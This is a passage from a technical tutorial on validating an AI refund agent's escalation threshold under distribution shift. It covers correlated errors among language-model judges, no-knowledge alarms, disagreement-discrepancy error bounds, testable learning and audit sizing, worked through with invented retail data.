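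Combining different pretrained models worked too. With a varied group of GPT, OPT and Llama models, the method's error on four reading-comprehension shifts was between 1.6% and 6.3%, compared with 4.0% to 24.4% for ATC. These results leave out the shifts where agreement didn't fit a line closely. The models are also old, with Llama 2 among the newest. The paper found the method unreliable for pretrained models used without further training, a group that includes an agent consisting of a commercial language model and a prompt.

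### How often language models make the same mistake

All of these methods work better when models make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models frequently gave the same answer when both were wrong. In an extreme case, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a newer pair of models may make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

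*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but without labels nobody can tell which one.

Some wrong answers are attractive to every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore argues for comparing models' agreement on wrong answers with how attractive each wrong answer is. The comparison is useful for studying why models fail together, but shared errors cause the same problem for a threshold designer whether they come from shared training data or a badly worded refund policy.

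Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of effective votes among k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of φ, is:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine together provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only as much as 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them.

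The correct answer in this test was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But item difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed no more than 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

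The rate of joint failure varies from test to test. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Four of the six errors came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had learned. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while each of 130 science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, since there were so many models and only four options per question.

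The same paper points out that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often every model on a panel is wrong at once. Three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two models' errors, could all be wrong together on 25% of cases, on 12.5%, or never. To measure how often this happens, a designer has to count the shared failures directly on labelled cases.

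### Thresholds based on agreement

A designer might use agreement between models as the confidence score, so that the agent acts alone only when other models reach the same decision. The three-judge example can illustrate how shared mistakes affect such a threshold if we treat Judge 1 as the agent.

| Agent acts alone (invented data) | Escalation rate, independent errors | Selective risk, independent errors | Escalation rate, shared mistakes on 10% | Selective risk, shared mistakes on 10% |
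|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 19.0% |
| If judge 2 agrees | 26.0% | 2.7% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| If judges 2 and 3 agree | 49.0% | 1.2% | 44.1% | 18.9% |

Each extra judge lowers selective risk if the judges' errors are independent. When the judges share mistakes, requiring the third judge's agreement raises selective risk from 15.4% to 18.9%, close to its level with no escalation, because this requirement sends many correct decisions to the overseer but none of the shared mistakes. The joint error rate falls only from 11.8% to 10.5%, while the number of reviews nearly doubles.

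*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of model judges, distinguishes mistakes that most judges make from mistakes concentrated in a smaller group. It proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges with correlated errors. This could help when a few nearly identical judges dominate a panel, but it can't help with the shared mistakes in the table, because no judge disagrees on those cases.

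#### One model asked many times

Some systems measure agreement by asking one model the same question repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on graduate-level science questions with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In 77% of the tests, at least 80% of the model's 50 answers matched, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement tests. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, when told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement tests. Part of the consistency came from a tendency to avoid option D, whichever answer was listed there.

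Ding also simulated escalating questions to GPT-4.1 when smaller models' answers varied. The combined system was right at most 36% of the time, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1-mini answered every question. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on these questions, despite seeming the stronger model, so escalating the hard ones to it didn't help.

In a small comparison of models from different companies, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Each model's preference for certain answer letters would have produced about five matches (38%). The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

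#### Choosing a second model

The retailer might look for a second model from another company in the hope that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

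false agreement = e₁e₂ + ρ × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims, and with a correlation of 0.36 they would both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

The measured results fit this pattern. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The retailer should therefore look for an accurate second model first,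 and test the pair on its 1,000 labelled requests instead of assuming that models from different companies make different errors.

They also measured what share of the claims accepted by both models in a pair were false, using the models' ordinary answers and correcting for a tendency to say yes. The typical rate was 8% to 37% on three data sets and below 3% on a fourth, which contained simple factual statements. Half of the claims were false by design, so the rate would be lower for an agent that is usually right. On film reviews, Dawid and Skene's method underestimated false agreement for most pairs, as expected from the three-judge example.

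### Logical alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel's method makes no assumption about how the judges' errors are related. It works out which accuracies are possible given the judges' answers, instead of estimating the actual accuracies, and raises an alarm if none of the possible accuracies meets the designer's requirement.

Suppose the agent refuses 520 of the new shop's 1,000 requests and a second model refuses 150. The retailer requires each model to be right on at least 80% of the requests that should be approved and at least 80% of those that should be refused. Let R be the number that should be refused. A model that meets the requirement refuses at least 0.8R requests. At most, it refuses all R of them plus 20% of the others, or R + 0.2(1,000 − R) = 0.8R + 200. So whatever R is, two models that both meet the requirement can differ by at most 200 refusals. These two differ by 370, so at least one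 of them fails the requirement.

By the same reasoning, the alarm goes off for any requirement above 63%. In general, a program tries every possible mix of correct answers and sets off the alarm if no mix would let all the judges meet the requirement. The program doesn't need the correct answer for any particular case.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues applied this to three language models that had graded a fourth model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as wrong and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. The alarm showed that the two models couldn't both have graded more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the wrong ones accurately. The answer key confirmed this and showed that neither model had met that standard. Mistral Large caught only 26 of the 237 wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 211 of them but accepted only 21 of the 44 correct answers.

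A second example has three possible verdicts. GPT-4 and a group of researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel checked all 351 possible mixes of correct verdicts and found that any requirement above 46% would trigger the alarm. Measured against other human experts, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties, so the alarm detected a failure but greatly understated it.

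Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) stresses in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that the alarm has no false positives as long as the questions have correct answers. But the alarm can't identify which judge is at fault. If the retailer's alarm goes off, the agent may be fine and the second model may be failing.

#### Why complete agreement rules nothing out

If two models give the same answer to every request, both could be right every time, wrong every time, or anything in between. No requirement can trigger the alarm, because the models could be right every time. The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that they are accurate.

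The simple version of the alarm compares only totals, so it would also fail to go off if two models each refused 200 requests but chose completely different ones. Comparing their decisions request by request would reveal the disagreement. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two models must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 40% of requests, at least one has an error rate of 20% or more.

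Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared mistakes without labels, by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 has made an error. If two models accept both claims, they have made the same error. The retailer could ask each model whether a request should be approved and, separately, whether it should be refused.

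With the correction for saying yes too often, these contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the models' false agreement, depending on the data set. Most of the rest were consistent mistakes, where at least one model rejected the true claim and accepted the false one. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that these answers alone can never rule out that every claim both models accept is false.

#### Using disagreements to reject a threshold

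A designer can use these results to reject a threshold but not to approve one. Suppose the refund agent would handle 550 requests at the new shop, with a 5% limit on selective risk. If a second model disagrees with it on 66 of them, the two error rates must add up to at least 12%, so at most one of the models can be within the limit. If the retailer then labels those 66 requests and finds that the agent was wrong on 30, the agent's selective risk on this batch is at least about 5.5%, so the threshold has failed.

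If the agent was wrong on only 10 of the 66, its selective risk is at least 1.8%. It could still be as high as 90%, because the models might share a mistake on all 484 requests where they agreed. To learn how many of those 484 decisions were wrong, the retailer has to use some of its audit labels on them.

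## Bounding errors with unlabelled cases

To launch with a 5% limit on selective risk, the retailer needs to know that the risk at the new shop is below 5%. An estimate that is accurate on average doesn't guarantee this. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) tested Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) on image classifiers under many kinds of shift. ATC estimates errors from the share of scores below a cut-off, and its estimates were off by 6.7 percentage points on average. But the predicted error rate was at least as high as the true one in only 30% of shifts, and in the rest it was too low by an average of 8.4 points. The underestimates also grew as the true error rate rose.

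Suppose the retailer used such a method to estimate a 4% error rate, then launched the agent. If the estimate was 8.4 percentage points too low, the agent would make about 68 errors in its 550 handled requests instead of 22, at an extra cost of about 370 units. An upper limit that is usually too high would lead to some unnecessary reviews but would protect the retailer from this mistake.

### A critic in place of the correct answers

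Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², gives an upper limit that holds under one assumption about the correct answers. It starts from a quantity called the disagreement discrepancy, or gap:

gap between two classifiers = disagreement rate on target cases − disagreement rate on source cases

A classifier's disagreement with the correct answers is its error rate, so for the agent:

target error rate = source error rate + gap between the agent and the correct answers

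This equation is always true, but the retailer can't compute the last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the correct answers with a critic, a second classifier that they train to agree with the first on source cases and disagree with it on target cases. They assume that the critic's gap is at least as large as the gap for the correct answers. If so:

target error rate ≤ source error rate + gap between the agent and the critic

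The assumption is plausible because nobody chose the correct answers to make the agent fail at the new shop, whereas the designer trains the critic to find the worst case. The critic must also be flexible enough to find it. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which choose answers using weighted sums of either the network's internal features or its logits (the raw scores it gives each answer). They cite evidence that linear classifiers on such features can remain accurate under large shifts, so a linear critic may come close to the correct answers.

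The designer trains several critics from different starting points, then measures their gaps on cases held out from training. Because these cases are only a sample, the full bound has a third term:

target error rate ≤ source error rate + gap + √[(n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T)]

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target cases, and δ is the risk of an unlucky sample the designer is willing to accept. The term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Source cases are used to estimate both the source error rate and the gap, so having too few of them widens the bound more than having too few target cases.

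### The bound at the new shop

Suppose a simple critic can reverse the agent's decisions in whole bands. Band B makes up 33.3% of handled requests at the old shop and 45.5% at the new one, so the largest gap, about 12 points, comes from reversing band B alone. Adding this to the agent's source selective risk of 4.7% gives a limit of about 17%, before adding the sampling term.

This limit is valid in both of the retailer's possible worlds, because the agent's selective risk rises by less than the critic's gap in each. It rises by 1.0 point in world 1, where the agent's accuracy in each band stays the same, and by 5.5 points in world 2, where the agent doesn't account for a local rule about opened electronics.

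World 2 does fall outside the theory, though, because Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the same rule gives the correct answer in both source and target. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) adds a term, λ, to the bound so that it also covers cases where the rules differ. λ is the lowest total of source and target error rates that any single classifier of the critic's type can achieve, and calculating it requires target labels. The assumption about the gap can fail too. If a policy change made the agent wrong on half of band A, its selective risk would be about 32%, and the unlabelled requests would look the same.

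With 750 source cases, 550 target cases and 95% confidence, the sampling term adds about 10 points to the limit, bringing it to about 27%. A better critic couldn't bring the limit down to 5%. A critic can always copy the agent, which gives a gap of zero, so the largest gap is never negative and the limit is at least 15%.

| Cases available (invented data, 95% confidence) | Sampling term |
|---|---|
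| 750 source, 550 target | 10.3 points |
| Half of these, with the rest used to train the critic | 14.6 points |
| 750 source, unlimited target | 8.9 points |
| 75,000 source, 75,000 target | 1.0 point |

If the agent's measured selective risk stayed at 4.7%, even 75,000 cases from each side would give a limit of at least 5.7%. Certifying 5% would take about 670,000 cases from each side and a gap of zero. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on how rare errors are, so a sharper inequality would need fewer cases. But the exact binomial limit on the agent's selective risk at the old shop is already 6.1%, so the retailer can't certify 5% at the new shop without more source labels.

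### How often the bound has held

Rosenfeld and Garg compared Dis² with four estimation methods on 11 image data sets, using δ = 1%. In this table, a prediction "held" if the predicted error rate was at least as high as the true one. The first three columns of results are for training methods that are not domain-adversarial, including ordinary training.

| Method | Average error (points) | Held | Average shortfall when it didn't hold (points) | Held, domain-adversarial training |
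|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 | 1.7% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 | 1.7% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 | 18.3% |
| Dis² on internal features | 28.1 | 100% | – | 100% |
| Dis² on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 | 75.0% |
| Dis² on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 | 41.7% |

Dis² on logits is less accurate than ATC on average, but it almost never underestimates the error. A critic that uses the internal features can disagree with the model in more ways, so its error bound is more likely to hold but much looser.

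Rosenfeld and Garg could explain the failure in the last column from the theory. Domain-adversarial training makes a network produce internal features that look the same for source and target cases. A critic with a large gap would distinguish the two sets, because it agrees with the model on one and disagrees on the other. The training therefore keeps the critic's gap small even if the model makes many errors on the target cases. A designer who has trained an agent this way shouldn't rely on the bound.

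A designer could instead add a safety margin to ATC. Rosenfeld and Garg learned the margin from all but one of the data sets and applied it to the one left out. With a margin intended to hold 95% of the time, ATC held in 94.4% of shifts and had the same average error as Dis², 15 points. But when it failed, its estimate was still almost 9 points too low on average. The designer would also need labelled data from other shifts to choose the margin.

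Target labels, once collected, can sometimes prove that the assumption was true. Among shifts with at least 500 target cases, Rosenfeld and Garg could prove it for 56% when the critic used internal features and 26% when it used logits. For the other shifts, the assumption was neither proved nor disproved. These results are encouraging for image classifiers, but we can't conclude from them that the assumption will hold for a new shop.

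Mishra and Liu designed their own method, ODD, to tighten the bound. Where source and target cases overlap, training rewards the critic both for agreeing and for disagreeing, which can make it needlessly pessimistic. They train another classifier to tell source from target cases, then reduce the critic's reward for disagreeing on target cases that look like source cases. In their tests with logits, this reduced the average error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of bounds that held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%.

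ODD assumes that in the overlapping region, the agent is wrong no more often on target cases than on source cases. World 2 violates this assumption because opened electronics look the same at both shops and only the rule has changed. The retailer would get a smaller upper limit on the error rate, but only by assuming that the problem it most needs to detect is absent.

### A flaw in the critic's training

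Designers can't train a critic on the gap directly, because a count of disagreements changes in jumps and gradient-based training needs a smooth quantity. Rosenfeld and Garg substitute a smooth loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two possible answers, a critic can minimise this loss perfectly and still miss the largest gap. The resulting limit is too low and may be invalid.

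The problem arises with inputs that are somewhat more common in the target data than in the source data. The critic should disagree with the model on all of these, because that adds more to target disagreement than to source disagreement. With K possible answers, however, agreeing gives a lower loss if an input's frequency in the source data is more than K/(2K − 2) of its frequency in the target data. For ten answers, this fraction is 0.56, so the critic learns to agree on an input that is 0.8 times as common in the source data as in the target data, even though disagreeing would increase the gap.

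Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for target cases:

loss = −log(1 − probability the critic gives to the model's answer)

They prove that this produces the largest gap with unlimited data and unrestricted critics. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss produced the larger gap almost 80% of the time. They also altered target images to make the bound fail. When they altered half of the images, the new loss produced the largest gap in every test.

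But when the designer set a very low target failure rate, the bound failed more often than that with either loss. Better training makes the critic more reliable, but it does not guarantee that the critic's gap exceeds the one for the correct answers.

The flaw doesn't affect the refund agent, because the agent chooses between only two answers and the two losses are equivalent in that case. The flaw could affect an agent that sorts complaints into ten categories or chooses among many tools.

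### Accepting with a guarantee, or refusing

Dis² always produces a limit, however different the two places are. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, an algorithm can also refuse to produce a classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require such an algorithm to meet two conditions with high probability:

- **Soundness.** If the algorithm accepts the target data, the classifier it returns has a low error rate there.
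- **Completeness.** If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could satisfy the first by always refusing.

One way to meet both conditions is to compare moments, which are averages of features and of their products. Suppose that at both of the retailer's shops, 20% of requests come from new accounts and 30% are for expensive items, but requests that are both make up 6% of the total at the old shop and 18% at the new one. The averages of the single features match, but the average of their product doesn't, so the algorithm refuses. A rule that treats expensive requests from new accounts differently would apply three times as often at the new shop, so any errors in it would matter more there.

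If the source and target inputs have the same moments up to some degree, the average squared difference between any two polynomials of low enough degree is about the same on both. A polynomial that predicts the answers well on source data will then also do well on target data, provided the correct rule lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on the source inputs. Klivans and colleagues prove that such a pair of polynomials exists for several classes of rule.

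The method assumes nothing about the target inputs, which is an advantage at an unfamiliar site, but it makes strong assumptions about the source inputs. The table includes results for neural networks that predict numbers, from *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025). In the table, d is the number of features and ε is the extra error the designer will accept.

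| Type of model | Source inputs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with no offset | Standardised bell curve or similar | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any linear classifier, imperfect labels | Standard bell curve, or random yes-or-no features | d to a power of roughly 1/ε² |
| Decision tree of size s | Random yes-or-no features | d to a power of roughly log(s/ε) |
| Sigmoid network with one hidden layer | Bounded, with limits on extreme values | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
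| Deeper network with smooth-enough units | Bounded, with limits on extreme values | Exponential in network size and 1/ε |

When ε is 5%, the exponent in the second row is about 400, ignoring constant factors. In the last row, the exponent grows with k^1.5 × 2^(t−1) / ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. For a network with 10 such units, a depth of 3 and ε of 0.1, this expression is more than 1,000. Language models are far larger, and their text inputs don't follow any of the distributions in the table.

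These algorithms also train and return their own classifier, so they don't certify an agent that the retailer already has. The retailer could use one of them to train a small model to replace the refund agent, but only if a model that simple could make the decisions well.

Even a successful test leaves λ unknown. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid an error term that grows with λ. Stavropoulos (2026) says in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ generally can't be estimated without test labels. Like any method without target labels, the test can't distinguish world 1 from world 2.

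The standard guarantee is loose even without a shift. It allows an error rate of λ, plus the lowest source error rate of any classifier in the class, plus ε. Without a shift, λ is twice that lowest rate, so the total is three times the lowest rate plus ε. A retailer with a 5% error limit would therefore need a class whose best model is wrong less than 1.7% of the time. Stavropoulos shows how to remove the source error term from the bound, but λ remains.

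The algorithm might reject the new shop's data even if the agent would work well there. It is required to accept only when the two input distributions are the same, and the retailer's shops clearly differ.

### Escalating the disputed cases

Refusing a whole shop is a crude response when an agent can escalate individual cases. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use critics to decide which cases a classifier should decline. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

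1. Train a classifier on the labelled source cases.
2. Look for a critic of the same type that agrees with the classifier on all the source cases but disagrees on as many target cases as possible.
3. Escalate every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no critic disagrees on more than a small share of the target cases.

If the correct rule is the same for source and target cases and belongs to the class of models that the algorithm searches, the trained classifier fits every source case and so agrees with the correct rule there. If the classifier were still wrong on too many of the remaining target cases, the correct rule would be a suitable critic and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm therefore stops only when the classifier is wrong on few of the remaining target cases.

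With probability at least 1 − δ, the joint error rate on target cases is at most 2ε* and the escalation rate on source cases is at most ε*, where:

ε* = √[8d × ln(2n) / n] + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n

In this formula, n is the number of cases from each side, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. It is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

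The retailer couldn't use this guarantee for a language model, whose VC dimension would be enormous. It could try a small linear model, with a VC dimension of 11, that predicts from ten numbers about a request whether the agent's decision is right. The agent would act alone only when the model predicts a right decision and no critic disputes the prediction. With 1,000 cases from each shop and 95% confidence, ε* is 86%, so the guarantee is useless. To guarantee a joint error rate of at most 5%, the retailer would need about 2.2 million cases from each shop, with labels for all the old shop's cases.

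More unlabelled requests can't always make up for a shortage of labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of model, the number of source labels needed grows in proportion to d divided by the square of the allowed rate of errors and rejections, however many target cases are available.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't directly limit the escalation rate at the new shop. That rate can exceed the source rate by up to the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs, which is at least 20 percentage points for the retailer's shops. If the new shop's requests were completely unfamiliar, Rejectron could escalate all of them.

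The assumption that some rule in the class is always right is also strong. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of cases in both places, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can always keep errors and rejections below a level proportional to √η. If η is 1%, √η is 10%. World 2 breaks the assumption in another way, because the agent's decisions on opened electronics are right at one shop and wrong at the other.

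Rejectron protects against a kind of attack that a fixed threshold can't detect. Suppose a fraudster finds one request that the agent wrongly approves with high confidence, and sends hundreds of copies. Each copy is above the threshold, but together they form an unusual cluster in the target data, and a critic that disagrees with the agent on that cluster can score highly. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. After training on lower-case letters, it achieved high accuracy, and most of what it rejected was capitals or repeated copies of letters that the classifier got wrong.

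The algorithm may also reject some groups of people much more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using it where that would be harmful, and recommend collecting more varied training data instead.

#### The cost of finding the critics

Rejectron needs a procedure that always finds the model with the fewest errors on a set of labelled cases, which can be very slow even for simple models. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that letting an algorithm refuse the whole target set, rather than individual cases, doesn't avoid the difficulty. If the source inputs can have any distribution, an efficient algorithm for refusing whole sets can be turned into one for refusing individual cases, and vice versa. For linear classifiers, an efficient algorithm of either kind would also solve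 a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

One of two ways around this obstacle is to assume that the source inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) does this for several kinds of rule, including those that combine a fixed number of linear classifiers. Its guarantee is still sensitive to imperfect rules. Suppose the lowest achievable source error rate is 0.5%, and the rule with the lowest combined error also gets 0.5% of source cases wrong. If the algorithm may escalate 10% of source cases, these errors alone add (0.5% + 0.5%) / 10%, or 10 percentage points, to the limit on the joint error rate.

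The other way is to ask for labels on cases that the algorithm chooses. Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that this makes case-by-case refusal efficient for linear classifiers, whatever the source distribution. The algorithm requests these labels before it receives any target cases. Before launch, the retailer could ask experts to decide invented requests designed to show exactly where the correct decision changes. However, the proof requires the same linear rule to be correct at both shops.

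### Using the bounds with current agents

Dis² is the easiest of these methods to use with a current agent because it works with an existing model as it is. For a language model that chooses from a fixed list, the designer needs only the model's score for each option. But there is little evidence on language tasks. Rosenfeld and Garg tested only image classifiers. Mishra and Liu added one set of online comments, which they classified using features from BERT, an early language model. They left large language models to future work.

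For an agent that writes free text, the designer could again reduce each run to success or failure, then train a critic to disagree with a second model's predictions of which runs succeed. The bound would then apply to the second model's error rate, and the designer would have to count that model's false predictions of success separately. Each complete run would count as one sample, so reducing the sampling term to 1 percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 75,000 runs from each side.

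## Deciding whether to launch, and how many labels to buy

The retailer now has 1,000 labelled requests from the old shop, 1,000 unlabelled ones from the new shop, and a provisional threshold at the lower edge of band B. It wants a selective risk of at most 5%. Before deciding, it can write down each claim the launch relies on and the result that would prove it wrong.

### A one-page validation record

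The record below assumes that the review team made fresh decisions on the 250 past requests in bands C and D, without seeing the recorded answers, and got 30 wrong.

| Claim (invented data) | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload: 420 to 480 reviews per 1,000 requests | Scores of 1,000 requests from the new shop | Later requests resemble these | Fewer than 400 or more than 500 escalations in the next 1,000 requests |
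| Selective risk is at most 5% if the agent handles A and B | None: most estimates are above 5% | Not applicable | 10 or more errors in 100 random handled requests |
| Selective risk is at most 5% if the agent handles only A | 10 errors in 500 at the old shop, for a 95% limit of 3.4% | Accuracy in band A is the same at both shops | 10 or more errors in 100 random requests from band A |
| Reviewers get at most 16% of escalated requests wrong | 30 errors in 250, for a 95% limit of about 16% | Reviewers do as well with a live queue at the new shop | 24 or more errors in 100 requests with known answers |

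The retailer should set the numbers in the last column before launch, so that nobody can explain away a bad result. An agent with a true error rate of 5% has less than a 3% chance of making 10 or more errors in 100 cases. Nine errors would neither refute nor support the claim.

The record should also name the agent's version, its prompt and the refund policy it follows, since changing any of them would make the evidence outdated.

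### When the estimates conflict

If the agent handles bands A and B, the five estimates of selective risk at the new shop range from 3.3% (using average confidence) to 10.0% (assuming label shift). Their average, 6.1%, means little because the estimates come from assumptions that contradict each other.

A safer rule is to plan for the highest estimate whose assumption is still credible. Here that is 10.0%, which assumes label shift, because the counts at the new shop fit that assumption exactly. The critic's limit of about 27% is higher, but it is a worst case rather than a competing estimate.

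At 10.0%, the provisional threshold fails. The retailer can raise the threshold, restrict the kinds of case the agent may handle, or escalate everything at first. To estimate the effect of restricting the kinds of case, suppose that 100 of the 250 new requests in band B are for electronics. In world 1, where accuracy in each band is unchanged, the agent would get 20 of these wrong. In world 2, where the agent doesn't know a local rule about opened electronics, it would get 45 wrong. In both worlds, it would get 5 of the other 150 wrong.

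| Agent handles (invented data, per 1,000 requests) | Reviews | Selective risk, worlds 1 and 2 | Cost, world 1 | Cost, world 2 | Cost, world 1, if reviewers err 12% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 450 | 5.6%, 10.2% | 698 | 898 | 1,130 |
| A, and B without electronics | 550 | 2.4%, 2.4% | 638 | 638 | 1,166 |
| A only | 700 | 2.0%, 2.0% | 748 | 748 | 1,420 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,960 |

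Excluding electronics from band B is the cheapest choice in both worlds if reviewers never err, but it works only if the retailer is right about where the extra errors are. Under label shift, most of them would be approvals of fraudulent requests, which could be for any product. Having the agent handle only band A costs another 110 units but avoids the errors in band B, whatever their cause.

The last column shows that escalating everything may not be the safest choice. If reviewers got 12% of all requests wrong, 120 in every 1,000 customers would receive a wrong decision, compared with 90 if the agent handled band A. Reviewers probably do better on the easy requests in band A than on the hard ones in the test, but they would have to get less than 2% of band A requests wrong to beat the agent.

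### How large an audit to buy

Suppose the retailer buys audit labels for n random handled requests and finds no errors. It can then state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below r, provided that:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

As at the old shop, this takes 59 labels for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. The retailer needs a larger sample to pass despite finding some errors.

| Errors found | Labels for a 5% limit | Labels for a 1% limit | Chance that an agent with a 2% error rate passes the 5% audit |
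|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 70% |

The smallest audit, with 59 labels, is a poor choice because it allows no errors. The agent's error rate in band A is 2% in both worlds, well within the limit, but the audit would still find at least one error and fail the band about 70% of the time. With 311 labels the retailer can allow up to 9 errors, and band A would pass about 90% of the time. For bands A and B together, the true error rate is above 5% in both worlds, so buying more labels would only make them more likely to fail.

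The retailer also has to choose the size of the audit in advance. Suppose it starts with 59 labels, extends the audit to 93 if it finds an error, and then to 124 if the agent still hasn't passed. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 5% would then pass about 9% of the time, instead of the intended maximum of 5%.

If a label costs 1 unit, the same as a review, the audit's 311 labels cost 311 units. Letting the agent handle band A saves 252 units per 1,000 requests compared with escalating everything, so the audit recovers its cost after about 1,200 requests, or about 6,200 if a careful expert charges 5 units per label. The next labels should go to the non-electronics requests in band B, because letting the agent handle them would save a further 110 units per 1,000 requests if it proves as accurate there as at the old shop.

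### A separate guarantee for each class

An agent can pass an audit of all its handled cases and still fail badly on one kind of case. Han and colleagues, who proved that no rule without target labels can be both safe and efficient in every possible world, also designed an audit that protects each class separately. As in their proof, each class must appear on the lists of plausible answers for at least, say, 90% of its own cases. The audit has three steps:

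1. Collect labelled target cases from each class and sort them by score.
2. Divide δ, the accepted chance that any guarantee is wrong, by twice the number of classes.
3. For each class, use the binomial distribution to find the tightest cut-off that meets the 90% requirement at that stricter confidence level. If the class has too few labels, put it on every list.

With 95% confidence overall, each of 60 classes needs 74 labels to avoid being put on every list, for a total of 4,440. With 345 classes, each needs 91, for a total of about 31,400. The number per class grows slowly, so the total depends mostly on how many classes there are.

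Those labels are enough to set a cut-off, but not necessarily a good one. Han and colleagues tested the audit on recordings of 60 human actions, comparing its lists with those from ordinary thresholds fitted to the same target labels without the joint guarantee. The audit's lists were 4.4 times as long with 79 labels per class and 2.3 times as long with 149. Han and colleagues also prove that halving the permitted error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels.

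Using very few target labels can be worse than using none. With 19 target labels per class, the ordinary thresholds set from those labels put the right answer on the list 75.7% of the time for the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for thresholds set from source labels. The target thresholds became better at about 42 labels per class.

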